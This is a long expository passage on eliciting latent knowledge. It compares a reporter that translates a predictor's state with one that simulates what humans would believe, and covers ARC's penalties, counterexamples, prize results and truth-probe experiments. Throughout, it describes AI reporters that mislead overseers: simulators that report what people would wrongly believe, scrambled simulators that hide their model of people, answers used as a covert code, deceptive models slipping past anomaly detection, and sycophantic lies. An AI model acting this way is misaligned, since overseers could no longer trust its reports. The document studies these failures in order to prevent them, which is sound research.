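| 16 | 80 bits | 2,040 bits | Translator, by 1,960 bits |
| 64 | 320 bits | 2,060 bits | Translator, by 1,740 bits |
| 256 | 1,280 bits | 2,080 bits | Translator, by 800 bits |
| **417** | **2,085 bits** | **2,087 bits** | **Crossing point** |
| 1,024 | 5,120 bits | 2,100 bits | Simulator, by 3,020 bits |
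| 4,096 | 20,480 bits | 2,120 bits | Simulator, by 18,360 bits |

If the reporter only has to answer questions about one kind of object, the translator needs *n* bits, the simulator needs as many as before, and the crossing point moves to about 2,110 cells. There would be no crossing point if the predictor had learned to track whole objects instead of cells, because each object would then be a single node and the translator would only have to match five names, however many cells the objects occupied.

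The counterexample assumes that the person's net is fixed, which may be wrong. People would have AI assistants, and a bigger budget for the predictor would probably mean better assistants too. The simulator would then have to imitate better-informed people, so it would also grow. But it may not grow as much as the translator, because there could be a limit to how complex a theory people can reach by doing science. The translator can't grow without limit either, since the physical world has finite complexity. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example of atoms and fields isn't very realistic. They are more concerned about existing networks, which already look so complicated inside that a long translation is plausible.

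A definition can also be much shorter than the pattern it picks out. Christiano and colleagues discuss a reporter that defines a diamond as some configuration of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly, and occurs in the earth's mantle, and then searches for a configuration that fits. A few facts might be enough to identify diamonds, whereas the human simulator needs everything people believe about them. But the simulator fits those facts too, because it reproduces human beliefs. The search would therefore need a rule that excludes it, and it isn't clear that a simple one exists.

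### Penalising computation time

A penalty on running time looks more promising. To answer even one question, the simulator has to do inference in the person's whole net. The predictor has already done its own inference before the reporter starts, so the translator can look up the result.

The translator could still take a long time if each human concept depends on a large share of the predictor's nodes. Suppose the translator has to read one node in a thousand, at one step per node, and the simulator always takes a billion steps. They take equally long when the predictor has 10¹² nodes, and with 10¹³ nodes the translator takes ten times as long.

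But the simulator's running time need not be fixed, because some inference problems are extremely hard. If the training questions forced it to do a trillion steps of inference, the tie would move to 10¹⁵ nodes. Developers would need questions that are hard to answer by human inference but easy to answer from the predictor's state, and the counterexample is that the training questions may not be like that. Inferring what an encrypted message says is very hard, for instance, but the predictor can't do it either, so neither reporter could answer the question. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that somebody will find suitable questions, and they thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones.

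Checking a reporter's answers for consistency across many scenes might make the simulator's task harder. In one of their examples, the vault repeatedly accesses a certain location in computer memory. The predictor has learned that this tampers with the camera 49% of the time, and it gives the vault a 1% chance of stopping the thief. People can see the memory access but don't know what it does, so they put the chance of tampering at 1% as well. The camera shows the diamond safe in about half of these scenes. The human simulator has to explain this in human terms, so it reports tampering in 25% of the scenes and a successful defence in another 25%, and hardly ever both. If the two events were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6% of scenes. The direct translator reports tampering in 49%, a defence in 1% and both in about 0.5%, which is what unrelated events would produce.

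Developers could penalise the simulator's odd pattern. To hide it, the simulator would have to compute where human expectations go wrong, which seems to require running the predictor many times. But a much smaller model might find most of the same errors. If that model is twice the size of the person's net and the predictor is a trillion times the size of that net, the simulator can run the smaller model repeatedly and still finish before the translator.

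Another variant also penalizes the reporter for the parts of the predictor's computation that it relies on. The simulator needs the final footage, which the predictor computes last, but the translator can stop once the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond. The counterexample is a thief who first hacks the camera so thoroughly that nobody could notice a theft, and who will steal the diamond only if the hack works. Once the thief controls the camera, the predictor can compute what people will believe before it can compute whether the diamond is gone. A reporter is therefore faster than an honest one if it answers "safe" as soon as the predictor has computed either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

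### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to its predictor. To tell whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's nodes 38 and 187 have the same value, which would mean nothing in most other predictors. The human simulator only has to find the footage, so it works with every predictor that represents footage in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising a reporter for working with many predictors.

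Nobody can count those predictors one by one. Their algorithm instead searches for the simplest predictor with which the reporter would still give plausible answers. If C is complexity, then

penalty = C(reporter) + C(actual predictor) − C(simplest predictor that works with the reporter)

The justification is that a translator's definitions specify where the predictor represents concepts, and so also describe part of the predictor. The translator and predictor together may therefore take fewer bits to describe than the simulator and predictor together.

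A bad reporter can respond by memorising the predictor. It compares the predictor in front of it with a stored description, behaves like the human simulator if they match, and gives nonsense answers if they don't. It therefore works with only one predictor, but it has to pay for the stored description. Suppose that the simulator takes 2,000 bits and the translator 3,000:

| | Predictor of 5,000 bits | Predictor of 800 bits |
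|---|---|---|
| Simplest predictor that works with the simulator | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Simplest predictor that works with the translator | 4,000 bits | 700 bits |
| Simulator's penalty | 2,000 + 4,500 = 6,500 | 2,000 + 300 = 2,300 |
| Memorising simulator's penalty | 7,000 + 0 = 7,000 | 2,800 + 0 = 2,800 |
| Translator's penalty | 3,000 + 1,000 = 4,000 | 3,000 + 100 = 3,100 |

The translator wins easily with the complex predictor and loses with the simple one. The translator's penalty is at least its own 3,000 bits, and the simulator's is at most 2,000 bits plus the complexity of the predictor. So the translator can win only if the predictor's complexity is more than 1,000 bits, the difference in complexity between the two reporters.

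A predictor can be simple to describe and have a vast number of nodes. A model of physics may apply a few laws to every atom, and the Game of Life has three rules. Such a predictor must also specify the world's starting state, including what people are like, which takes many more bits. Christiano and colleagues doubt that these extra bits make the penalty work, because the simulator describes how people answer just as well as the translator does, but they leave the question open.

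### What the 2022 contest added

At the start of 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that would survive every counterexample found so far. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists the features that make the problem hardest. The predictor's net is far larger than the person's and uses very different concepts (an "ontology mismatch"), yet it has a shorter description. Each human concept depends on a fixed share of the predictor's nodes, and inference in the person's net is easy. The同 document acknowledges that such situations may not come up in practice.

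*ELK prize results* reports that the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. The judges had already considered most of the approaches, but some of the tricks and counterexamples were new to them.

Several entrants hoped to recognise the simulator by the model of a person it contains, which another network should be able to use to predict what people will do. The counterexample is a scrambled simulator, which gives the same answers but encodes its model of the person so that other networks can't use it. Scrambling also defeats a stronger version of the many-predictors penalty, which is based on whether a reporter could easily be adapted to other predictors. Scrambling makes the simulator longer and slower, but it can still be shorter and faster than the translator if the translator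 is much longer and slower to begin with.

The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI system, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. A direct translator should do well because its answers carry real information. But a reporter could also use its answers as a code. For example, if people have no idea what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter can make up answers about it to pass other information to the AI system.

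Another winner, Sam Marks, proposed that small changes in the world should produce only small changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief tries to hide the theft behind a screen that shows the diamond in place. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on until, on the tenth, it goes up between two frames of the video. The simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe, while the translator's answer stays the same. But the penalty has to measure the size of a change by its effect on the predictor's state. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes the world it describes. As with Gärdenfors's convex regions, the test depends on the space in which we apply it.

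Other entrants suggested training on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that the model would extrapolate to the truth. But, as with AI-assisted labelling, the model might learn to imitate a better-informed evaluator who is still fallible. Labelling each judgement with the evaluator's quality would discourage this, but the model might then learn how evaluators at each level of quality produce their judgements. That would not ensure good behaviour at a level no real evaluator reaches. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses a related method with language models. It conditions a model on varying levels of oversight quality during training and on the standard of an ideal evaluator during use.

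One group of winning proposals tried to keep the distance between the two sets of concepts small. Developers would train a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and penalise only the changes to the reporter from one predictor to the next. If updating a translator takes 100 bits at each step and switching to a simulator takes 2,000, the penalty favours the translator, even if its total length eventually reaches 3,000 bits. The counterexample is a predictor that gains a second way of modelling the world, such as tracking cells in the Game of Life after tracking only whole objects. Even if the predictor gives the new method very little weight at first, the translator needs a complete set of new definitions. If these take 3,000 bits, using a simulator for whatever the predictor represents in the new way incurs a smaller penalty.

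The counterexample to the complexity penalty keeps the person, the room and the question the same and changes only the predictor, which reverses the ranking of the two reporters. When the predictor switches from objects to atoms, the answer to "Is the diamond there?" takes longer to express in the predictor's terms, although the question itself is no harder.

This change affects the two reporters unequally, unlike the exchange of green and grue. The predictor forecasts footage, so it has to represent footage whatever other concepts it uses. The simulator therefore always has a convenient starting point, while the translator may not. Friedl and colleagues' proofs assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so they leave out this difficulty.

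The counterexamples show that a penalty can fail, but not how often it would. When the original report appeared, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the problem is solvable even in the worst case.

### Later work by the same researchers

By late 2022, Christiano and Xu had turned to a different approach. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), keeps the vault example and still aims to distinguish a safe diamond from one that only appears safe. An ARC summary describes the approach as a search for the "reason" behind correlations in a model's output. Successive frames from the vault may agree because the diamond stays in place or because a hacked camera keeps showing the same picture. In 2024, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* listed most of the original report's approaches as ones ARC was no longer pursuing.

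Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In the comments on the announcement, *Returning to ARC*, he distinguishes two ways to make a model behave well in new situations. Developers can train it on the usual loss and adjust the architecture, the regulariser or the order of the training data, hoping that it generalises well. Or they can define a loss that captures how the model would behave in situations they cannot reproduce in training. The complexity and speed penalties belong to the first approach, and Christiano says that ARC is pursuing the second. He wants a method that would work even if every competitive way of training powerful models led them to pursue whatever was rewarded in training.

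*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's plan. The plan is to detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate the model's behaviour without simply running it, and apply the estimates to safety questions. Christiano gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

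This plan still uses simplicity, but applies it to facts about the data. In 2025, a former researcher at the organisation asked in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* where it would draw the line between facts that need an explanation and those that don't. If it can accept without explanation that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", it might also accept that "the model always behaves nicely", and a deceptive model could then go undetected. A researcher who had since returned to the organisation replied in 2026 that no line is necessary, because the method favours simpler facts. The fact about "Obama" uses only a tiny set of the model's parameters, while the claim that the model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the whole model. This comparison measures a fact's simplicity by the parameters that a trained model uses to represent it, so it too depends on what the model has already learned.

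## Complexity measured relative to what the model already knows

A reporter reads the predictor's internal state, so it can use anything the predictor has already computed. We should therefore compare reporters by how much each one adds to the predictor. This is measured by the conditional complexity of *x* given *y*, written K(*x*|*y*), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when given *y* as input.

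If *y* already contains *x*, the program only has to specify where to find it. Picking out one node among a million takes about 20 bits, since 2^20 is about a million, and one among a trillion takes about 40. Anything the predictor represents in one place is therefore a primitive for the reporter, however long its definition would be in other terms.

Suppose for illustration that a model of the person watching the vault takes a million bits to write from scratch, but that a reporter can find and use one in 100 bits if the predictor contains it. Suppose also that defining a diamond takes 10,000 bits in terms of atoms, and 60 bits if the predictor has its own representation of diamonds. If we ignore everything else the reporters need:

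| What the predictor represents | Human simulator | Direct translator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms only | 1,000,000 bits | 10,000 bits | Translator, by 990,000 bits |
| Atoms and the person | 100 bits | 10,000 bits | Simulator, by 9,900 bits |
| Atoms and diamonds | 1,000,000 bits | 60 bits | Translator, by 999,940 bits |
| Atoms, diamonds and the person | 100 bits | 60 bits | Translator, by 40 bits |

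A simulator has to contain everything the person believes, and therefore be long, only if the predictor has no model of the person. If the predictor represents both the person and diamonds, each reporter has to specify little more than where to find the representation it needs. The translator could then easily be longer than the simulator, for example if the predictor's representation of diamonds is spread over many nodes and its model of the person is all in one place.

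### Reusing the model of people

The second row is the case Christiano worried about in 2021, in which a system could reuse its model of people to produce S. He considered a system that watches several days of video and then answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. Human labellers supply the answers for training. To follow S, the system only has to look up what its model of the world predicts the labellers will write. To follow T, it needs rules for translating that model into English. S and T give different answers if the system predicts that someone will blackmail Alice and that the labellers won't find out.

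Christiano's illustrative figures are a trillion bits for the model of the world, 1,000 for looking up people's answers and 10,000 for the translation. Both rules need the model of the world, so its trillion bits cancel out and S is simpler by 9,000 bits.

But a model of people should contain a lot of information about language, which an honest system might reuse. Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post based on work with Christiano, considers whether this would close the gap. A system that follows S can treat the question as a string of characters and look up how a person would respond, whereas one that follows T has to understand the question. Hubinger thinks it very plausible that the honest system could take this understanding from the model of people, but describes two cases in which it might not be able to. If the model represents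 people as networks of neurons, there may be no easy way to read the meanings of words from it. If it represents their reasoning directly, it will include their mistakes, and the simplest way to extract the meanings may copy those mistakes and so produce S again.

### Making honest answers pay for themselves

Christiano's proposed remedy was to make the honest answers "pay for" their own complexity. Instead of modelling people and getting language from the model, the system would start with language and use it to work out much of the model of people. It would have two outputs, or heads. One gives honest answers and the other predicts what a person would answer. We can describe the prior as a procedure with two stages:

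1. Choose both heads at random, along with part of the model of the world that leaves out how people answer questions.
2. Choose the rest of the model at random, and keep choosing again until the two heads agree on every training question.

Nobody would run this procedure literally, but training could try to find the choices most likely to have produced the labels under it.

Most random models of a person would not use English correctly, so the heads would disagree. If only one in 2^10,000 would use it correctly, then requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits in the second stage. The two heads together take 11,000 bits, so the total beyond the trillion is 1,000 bits, the same as for the simulator alone.

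Scherlis (2022), in *Understanding the two-head strategy for teaching ML*, gives the general rule. Let *a* be the choice made in the first stage and *b* the choice made in the second. Then

new probability of (*a*, *b*) = old probability of (*a*, *b*) / probability that a random *b* passes the test, given *a*

The boost is largest when the test is hard to pass. The post compares this to opening a door. Many different movements will open a door that only needs a push, but a complicated lock opens only with the right key. We can therefore infer much more about how someone opened a door if it had such a lock.

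At best, this procedure produces a tie. The system can always make the heads agree by turning one into a copy of the other, so agreement can't save more bits than the honest head needs. To break the tie, Christiano proposed adding some questions that an ordinary labeller gets wrong and a more careful process, perhaps with AI assistance, gets right. The honest head fits these labels, and so does a head that predicts the careful process. He supposed that predicting the careful process takes 2,000 bits, because a system has difficulty simulating assistants as large as itself. The honest head paired with the ordinary labeller takes 1,000 bits beyond the model of the world, while two heads that predict the careful process take 2,000.

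The honest head's 1,000-bit advantage comes from the assumption that the careful process is harder to describe than the ordinary labeller. Christiano also had to assume that the careful process and the ordinary labeller usually agree, so that requiring them to agree saves few bits. The method still needs some correct labels from cases where D holds.

### Conditions that anyone can use

Hubinger found that a simulator can exploit the same reduction in complexity. The procedure lets a system impose any condition on the second stage, and only the statement of that condition adds to the system's complexity. A system that follows S could require its model of the world to predict one half of each training input from the other half. This condition may be simple to state, yet it could determine most of the model, including the part that describes how people use language.

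An honest system can impose the same condition, but agreement between its heads reduces the number of bits it needs by much less. Suppose that predicting the inputs already determines 9,000 of the 10,000 bits about language. Agreement then reduces the total by only the remaining 1,000, so the honest system needs 10,000 bits beyond what the two systems share, while the simulator needs 1,000, which restores the original gap of 9,000 bits.

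One repair is to require the heads to agree on all possible inputs, so that the condition contains no information about the training data. But the heads are supposed to disagree when the person is fooled, so the requirement must apply only to questions the person can understand and answer correctly. The system therefore needs something close to a definition of D. If that definition is "the heads agree", the condition is always satisfied and saves nothing.

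The system can also satisfy the condition by choosing a model of a person who understands nothing, because it then never has to check whether the heads agree. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it basically fatal to the repaired version. Requiring agreement only on basic facts about the world might avoid the problem, if someone can define these facts without mentioning people, which Hubinger thinks may not be very difficult.

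### How long a translation can be

Both versions of the proposal try to offset the length of the translation. Another approach is to show that the translation can't be too long. The Alignment Research Center wanted a method that would work however complex the translator was. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that no practical search could find an arbitrarily complex translator, so a solution would have to limit the translator's complexity.

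To set a limit, Demski defined what it means for information to be accessible. A program receives a complete record of the predictor's computation and returns two bits. The first indicates whether the program can answer the question in this case, and the second is the answer. The predictor has L-knowledge of the answer if the first bit is yes and

length of the program in bits + log₂(running time in steps) < L

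For example, a program of 6 bits that runs for 8 steps scores 6 + 3 = 9, so it establishes L-knowledge for any L above 9. The program must be right whenever it signals that it can answer, because if it only had to be right in one particular case, either "always yes" or "always no" would be enough.

Demski wanted the definition to exclude information that nobody could use. A book about a faster way to sort lists helps a programmer sort them faster, but not if the book is encrypted. The formula doesn't fully capture this difference. Trying all 2^128 keys of a cipher adds about 128 bits to the score, plus a little for the work on each key. A 1,000-bit program that breaks the cipher this way therefore scores much lower than a 10,000-bit translator that finishes almost at once. The choice of formula determines which answer counts as more accessible in this example, although Rubi Hudson, who developed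 Demski's idea further, thought that the exact formula mattered little as long as the score rose with both length and time.

Demski also conjectured that if a system's plans depend on a fact, the system has L-knowledge of it for some fairly low L. If so, a reporter that could answer every question up to that level would reveal any hidden fact the system used in its plans.

Christiano replied that the translator's complexity may already be limited. By his definition, the predictor knows a fact only if that fact changes its behavior in a way that improves its predictions. He hoped this meant the translator can't be much more complex than the predictor plus a term that depends only on the person's model of the world. Learning both together might then not be much harder than learning the predictor alone.

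Hudson objected that some questions need further computation. A predictor may represent the diamond's position and the vault's boundaries without working out whether the diamond is inside the vault. The translator then has to work that out itself, and there is no limit to how complicated such steps can become or how many questions people might ask. Hudson also thought that Christiano's definition could leave out the facts that matter most. If a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, what happens behind the screen no longer affects the predicted picture, so the predictor might not count as knowing it.

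Hudson's first objection is less serious for a single question, and the vault's owner may only need answers to a few. People can break a question into simpler ones until the predictor's state contains the answers, and the total length of the steps then limits the complexity of the translation. But even a firm limit would not show which of the two reporters is simpler. In Christiano's example, the predictor takes a trillion bits. A translator of 10,000 bits is far below that limit but still more complex than a simulator of 1,000 bits.

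### Rules that ignore the predictor

Leo Gao argued in 2022 that any reliable rule for choosing a reporter has to take the predictor into account. A simple example shows why. Suppose that two predictors, A and B, make identical forecasts but store their information differently:

| | Node 5 | Node 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | The diamond is there | The picture shows a diamond |
| Predictor B | The picture shows a diamond | The diamond is there |

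In the training scenes nobody is fooled, so the two nodes always agree. A reporter that reads node 5 is a direct translator for A and follows S for B. A rule that always chooses this reporter is right about A and wrong about B, and a rule that always chooses the reporter that reads node 9 makes the opposite mistake. Any penalty that depends only on the reporter's own structure has the same problem.

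One reader of the argument objected that a translator connected to the wrong predictor should produce nonsense. This is probably right for most pairs of predictors, and the training labels would then eliminate that reporter. But the argument needs only one pair like A and B, so it shows that such a rule can fail but not how often it would.

Conditional complexity depends on the predictor, but it still favours the simulator if the predictor represents people and atoms but not diamonds. Rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's state doesn't help either. The Alignment Research Center points out that a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit what a person can see. Its answers would then vary as the reward requires without reporting what the predictor had computed.

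*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (2022) describes the human simulator as only one example of a reporter that learns to reason for itself instead of reading the predictor. Such a reporter learns to answer questions at a human level, and the post argues that this ability won't extend to harder ones. A rule based on the predictor's internal computation might do better. In the example, the node for the diamond helps determine the node for the picture, so the two nodes play visibly different roles in the computation even though their values match in the training scenes.

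### Speed and circuit size

A penalty on running time seems to favour the translator because it can reuse the predictor's work. Hubinger examined the case for such penalties in 2022 and remained sceptical that they could solve the problem on their own. A program penalised only for running time can store the training answers in a table and look them up. To prevent this, developers have to penalise length as well, and the combined penalty may again favour a short simulator over a long translator.

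A program chosen for speed can also fail on new cases. Suppose a learner must predict how balls bounce in a box, and in training each ball collides only with its near neighbours. The fastest program checks only for collisions between those neighbours, so it fails once the balls mix, while the simplest program checks every pair and keeps working. Hubinger adds that a fast system that searches for its own methods may favour simple ones because they are easier to find, so the developers' penalty would not determine the method it finally used.

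On the other hand, human brains have a lot of memory but calculate slowly, and they still learn complex tasks. Hubinger prefers to measure circuit size, the number of basic logic gates needed for the computation. Longer programs and longer calculations both need more gates, so developers don't have to choose how much weight to give each. But nobody has shown that circuit size weights them correctly for the vault.

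Hubinger and a colleague then used circuit size to improve the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. They began with a cheaper way to cheat. In the earlier example with a predictor of 5,000 bits, the translator's penalty was 4,000 bits, and a simulator that memorised the whole predictor had a penalty of 7,000. Suppose the simulator instead memorises only the predictor's length and gives nonsense answers for anything shorter. If this takes 20 bits, its penalty is

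2,020 + 5,000 − 5,000 = 2,020 bits

and it wins easily.

The improved penalty measures how much more information we need to identify the predictor once we know that the reporter works with it. Knowing the predictor's length leaves 2^5,000 possible predictors, so the cheating simulator would need another 5,000 bits. Memorising individual gates doesn't help either, because the reporter grows by about one gate for each gate it checks.

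A direct translator depends on the details of almost the whole predictor. The simulator depends only on the predictor's model of people. On the new measure, the translator therefore wins if

size of translator < size of simulator + size of the predictor without its model of people

If the predictor has a million gates and uses 200,000 of them to model people, and the simulator has 50,000, then the translator can have up to 850,000 gates and still be preferred to the simulator. Without the extra term, it would need fewer than 50,000. A small predictor that needs a very large translator remains a counterexample.

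### Concepts that any learner might form

The translator would be short without any special penalty if the predictor already used human concepts. Some researchers hope the predictor will use them, because they think certain concepts are useful to almost any learner. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth sets up the question mathematically. Two agents agree on what they observe and on how to divide it into parts, such as the views from two cameras, but they explain it with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variables must fully explain how the parts are related, meaning that the parts are independent once we fix the values of those variables.

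This limits how different their concepts can be. Suppose we can read the value of one agent's concept from either camera alone. The other agent's variables must then determine that value too. If they didn't, the value could still vary after we had fixed those variables, and both cameras would vary with it, so the cameras would not be independent.

If no camera in the vault is ever fooled, the presence of the diamond is a concept of this kind. But if a thief can feed old footage to both cameras, either one shows only whether there appears to be a diamond. The argument then guarantees that both agents can recover the appearance, which is what S needs, but not that they can recover whether the diamond is really there. To extend the guarantee to T, we would need parts of the observations that the thief can't fake.

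Language models plausibly acquire human concepts because they learn from human writing, but Gao also doubts that they would keep them. With unlimited computing power, the best way to predict a room would be to simulate every molecule in it. So even if learners share our concepts at some level of ability, they should eventually abandon them, perhaps before they become powerful enough to be dangerous. Extrapolating from evidence that larger models use more human-like concepts therefore calls for caution. Gao adds that a model could apply human concepts correctly but store them in such a tangled form that a translator would still be long.

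Gao also questions which concepts a model would learn from people. Suppose a model predicts whether someone will call an object a tree. The person means real trees but will accept a good papier-mâché one. To predict the person's answers, the model needs the procedure the person uses, which the fake can fool, not the better concept the person would reach after studying biology.

Gao credits Collin Burns with an opposing argument. Suppose we had a list of correct answers to questions that no one could answer at the time, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. We could define the truth as whatever feature of the model matches the list. If there are a million candidate features and each answer rules out half of those that remain, 20 answers are enough to identify one. The truth would then have a very short description given the model. Gao replies that a short description can require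 an enormous amount of computation, and that the same translation might be very long when written as a neural network. The developers also don't have the 20 answers, since these are labels for cases where people don't know the truth.

### Interpretations that make the labels true

Even a reporter that always translates the predictor's state might translate it wrongly. In an objection from mathematical logic, the reporter assigns each word to something in the predictor and says whatever is true under that assignment. But training selects for an assignment that makes the teacher's answers true, so the reporter could assign "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs if this happened to fit all the labels.

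Enough labels will eliminate most accidental matches. If a predictor has a trillion nodes that match yes-or-no labels only by chance, about 930 of them will fit 30 labels, but probably none will fit 60. If the reporter can also combine nodes, there are more candidates to rule out, but each extra bit needed to specify a candidate requires only about one more label.

A systematic reinterpretation is harder to eliminate. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians know how to construct one. A reporter could work out what the teacher would answer, then construct an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes this answer true. The reporter would technically be translating, but it would agree with S on every question, so more labels from the same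 teacher would fit it equally well. Developers would have to restrict which interpretations are allowed, much as Lewis restricted the vocabulary of scientific theories to natural properties.

The same objection includes a proposal to train the reporter on the judgements of experts who study what the parts of a neural network represent. The experts could follow each concept from the point in training when it first appears, while the predictor is still small enough to understand. Training on their judgements would reward the reporter for using the predictor's structure. But the experts would then be the supervisor, and if they systematically misread the network, training would favour a reporter that follows S.

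## What trained models learn from fallible labels

Researchers can take language models that are already trained, train them further on imperfect labels, and see how they answer where T and S differ. Such an experiment can show that a model learned one rule more easily, but not that the rule is simple. A rule is simple if it has a short description in some stated language. A feature is prominent in a model if it accounts for a large share of the variation in the model's activations, the values its units take as it processes a text. Prominence depends on what the model learned earlier, so a short rule can be hard for a particular model to find.

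Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, collected pairs of poems in which only one poem contained the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. A single line of Python can apply this rule, but a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did no better than chance when it had to label the pairs without any correct examples. They asked the model only which poem was better, and it doesn't judge poems by whether they contain the word "sun".

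### Labels that fit together

Wen and colleagues designed the poem task to defeat their own method, which lets a pretrained model label a data set by itself. The method searches for labels with a high score on

*a* × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where *a* sets the balance between the two parts. The contradictions are elementary ones, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. Without this part, labelling everything "true" would score very well. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score.

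Training Llama 3 models on these labels worked as well as training them on correct ones, both for checking school mathematics and for recognising common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues also compared the method with fallible human annotators on a task where the model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which one the man wrote. The annotators were right about 60% of the time on the test examples and 53.8% on the training examples. The model reached 80% with its own labels, the same as with correct labels. Prompting it with the human labels left much of this ability unused.

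So the right answers were easy for these models to find once the prompt had named the task. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates this to description length. It measures the coherence of a set of answers by the probability the pretrained model assigns to the whole set, and shows that the most coherent set also has the shortest description when that model is the prior. For example, a set of 100 yes-or-no labels takes about 15 bits if the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the ones before it, and 100 bits if it gives each a probability of 0.5.

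On this account, the method chooses the labels that are simplest to describe in a language the pretrained model supplies. A model trained differently would give the same labels a different description length. A popular misconception could have a shorter description than the truth if it appeared often enough in the model's training data.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when the data contain a strong distraction. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random:

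| Feature added to one solution | Effect on most methods |
|---|---|
| A character in the prompt agrees with it | Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Accuracy changed by less than 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Accuracy changed by less than 2 points |

They also used political statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for accuracy and for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, the answers from nearly every method matched political leaning better than accuracy, including those from a method trained on correct labels for an easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger. The vault's owner similarly has correct labels for easy scenes but none for hard ones.

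Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement and political leaning are more salient in the model than truth. But they infer this from how much each feature interfered with the methods, so salience is not yet an independent explanation of the result. An 8-billion-parameter model may also lack the knowledge needed to classify many political claims. In either case, the experiment shows that the methods found a competing feature instead of truth in one model's activations, and it doesn't measure the length of any rule.

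### How far a truth probe carries over

Many of these experiments use linear probes, which multiply each activation in one layer by a weight and add up the results. Researchers train these weights on labelled statements and leave the model unchanged. They usually report AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe gets every comparison backwards.

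*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes find a representation of truth already in the model or create it. On statements about classes of animals, four kinds of probe all scored 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B. With the model's weights randomized, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.58. The direction that separated true from false statements in this model therefore came from pretraining.

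A probe that is perfect on its own kind of statement can still have learned the wrong rule. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual sentences without the word "not" and tested them on negated ones. In such a test, two rules fit the training labels equally well:

| Sentence | Is it true? | Would it be true without "not"? | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|
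| Lyon is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lyon is in Peru | No | No | Yes |
| Lyon is not in France | No | Yes | No |
| Lyon is not in Peru | Yes | No | No |

The rule in the third column is the truth with the answer flipped whenever the sentence contains "not", just as S is T with the answer flipped where D holds. Probes on layers 4 to 10 behaved like this rule, scoring nearly perfectly on plain sentences and about 0 on negated ones. Probes on the middle layers, trained on the same sentences and labels, gave the right answers for negated sentences too.

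Here the labels stay the same, but the learned rule changes with the representation. However, the early layers may not yet have combined "not" with the rest of the sentence. If so, the truth wasn't available to those probes, and we can't infer from the result which of two available rules was easier.

Results on transfer between subjects are mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on seven data sets and found that the directions for truth were mostly at right angles to one another. Most probes did much worse on other tasks, and training on a mixture of tasks did not solve the problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found better transfer in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but they did not detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The paper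 also notes that poor transfer doesn't prove that no general truth direction exists, since the probe may have missed it.

Sycophancy matters here because it separates the facts from what a person would approve of. Probes transferred between sycophantic lies and the other types of lie much better in the base models, which had only been through pretraining, than in the chat models. The training that turns a base model into a chatbot had apparently moved sycophancy into a different part of the activations. Further training can therefore change how well a truth probe generalises, even though the facts and their descriptions in English stay the same.

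Model size matters too. Canavan and colleagues used their probe for number comparisons to distinguish safe computer commands from malicious ones. It scored 0.87 in a model with 70 billion parameters and 0.67 in one with 8 billion. The larger model probably knows more about malicious commands, so the gap may reflect how much each model knows as well as how prominent that knowledge is.

### Supervisors whose errors have a pattern

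In OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, a small supervisor model labelled examples for training a larger student model. Students usually agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

The copying grew worse during training. When a student learned people's preferences from a much weaker supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On language tasks, the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

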